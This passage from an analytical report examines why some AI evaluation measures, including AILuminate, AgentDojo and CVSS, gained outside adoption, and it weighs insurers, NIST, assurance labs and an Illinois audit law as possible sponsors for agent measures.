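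MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for its speed tests of AI hardware, tried to establish a common measure by first bringing many organisations together. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, which grades how safely chat systems respond to requests in twelve categories of hazard, such as violent crime. MLCommons, whose members include companies that build AI systems, published the first grades itself. Involving potential users in writing a standard can make agreement easier, but it leaves fewer outsiders who could adopt it.

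### What a list of successes can't prove

CVSS, the time horizon, AgentDojo and AILuminate are in this comparison because people had heard of them. Their makers all published a good deal about how the measures work, but that doesn't show that openness made them successful. If 80% of all measures, successful or not, were equally open, and openness made no difference, there would still be a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that four successful measures were all open. *AgentAudit* and HCS-25 are fairly open too, and neither has a known outside user.

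The four also measure narrower things than trustworthiness: the severity of a flaw, the length of a task, resistance to hidden instructions, and responses to hazardous requests. Outsiders may find a narrow measure easier to check and to fit into their own work. Or narrow measures may just be more common, and many others may have disappeared. We can't tell which explanation is right from these cases because they are all successes.

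A better test would start before anyone knew which measures would be adopted. A researcher could list every agent measure published in one year, record whether and when each got open data, outside replications and a sponsor, and count its users three years later.

### Possible sponsors in late 2026

Insurers are promising sponsors because they lose money if they rely on a bad measure. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company developed the AIUC-1 standard and also insures agents, so its own use of the certificate isn't independent adoption. The evidence would be much stronger if an unrelated insurer charged less for certified agents and found that they had fewer claims.

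An insurer would need a lot of data to tell whether certified agents lead to fewer claims. Suppose 2% of uncertified agents and 1% of certified ones led to a claim each year. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, the insurer would need a year of records on about 2,300 agents of each kind. Even then, certification might not be the cause, because careful companies might be more likely to seek it and their agents might have had fewer claims anyway.

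NIST helped CVSS spread and could similarly help a measure for agents. In February 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced an initiative on agent standards, whose aims include making agents secure and able to work together. The initiative could eventually favour one measure, but NIST didn't endorse any by announcing it. Makers can give the impression of an endorsement by describing how their work fits NIST's. In the AIVSS specification, for example, OWASP explains how its scores support each part of NIST's framework for managing AI risk. OWASP drew that connection itself, and it doesn't show that NIST uses the scores.

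New laboratories also offer to test agents. On 10 November 2026 the Responsible AI Institute (2026) launched the TrustX Assurance Lab, which it describes as "independent" and "vendor-neutral". The announcement is less than a month old and does not show whether customers rely on the service. Such a laboratory could be useful if it re-ran other people's measures, but designing its own score would add to the number of home-grown metrics.

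The firmest commitment so far is an Illinois law, passed in July 2026, that will require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to do so. Developers will have to pay for audits whether or not their customers ask for them, which gives auditors a reason to invest in methods. But as with the Capability Maturity Model, those methods won't necessarily be good. The audits will also cover developers, not individual agents, so they may be little help to a buyer choosing between two agents built on the same company's model.
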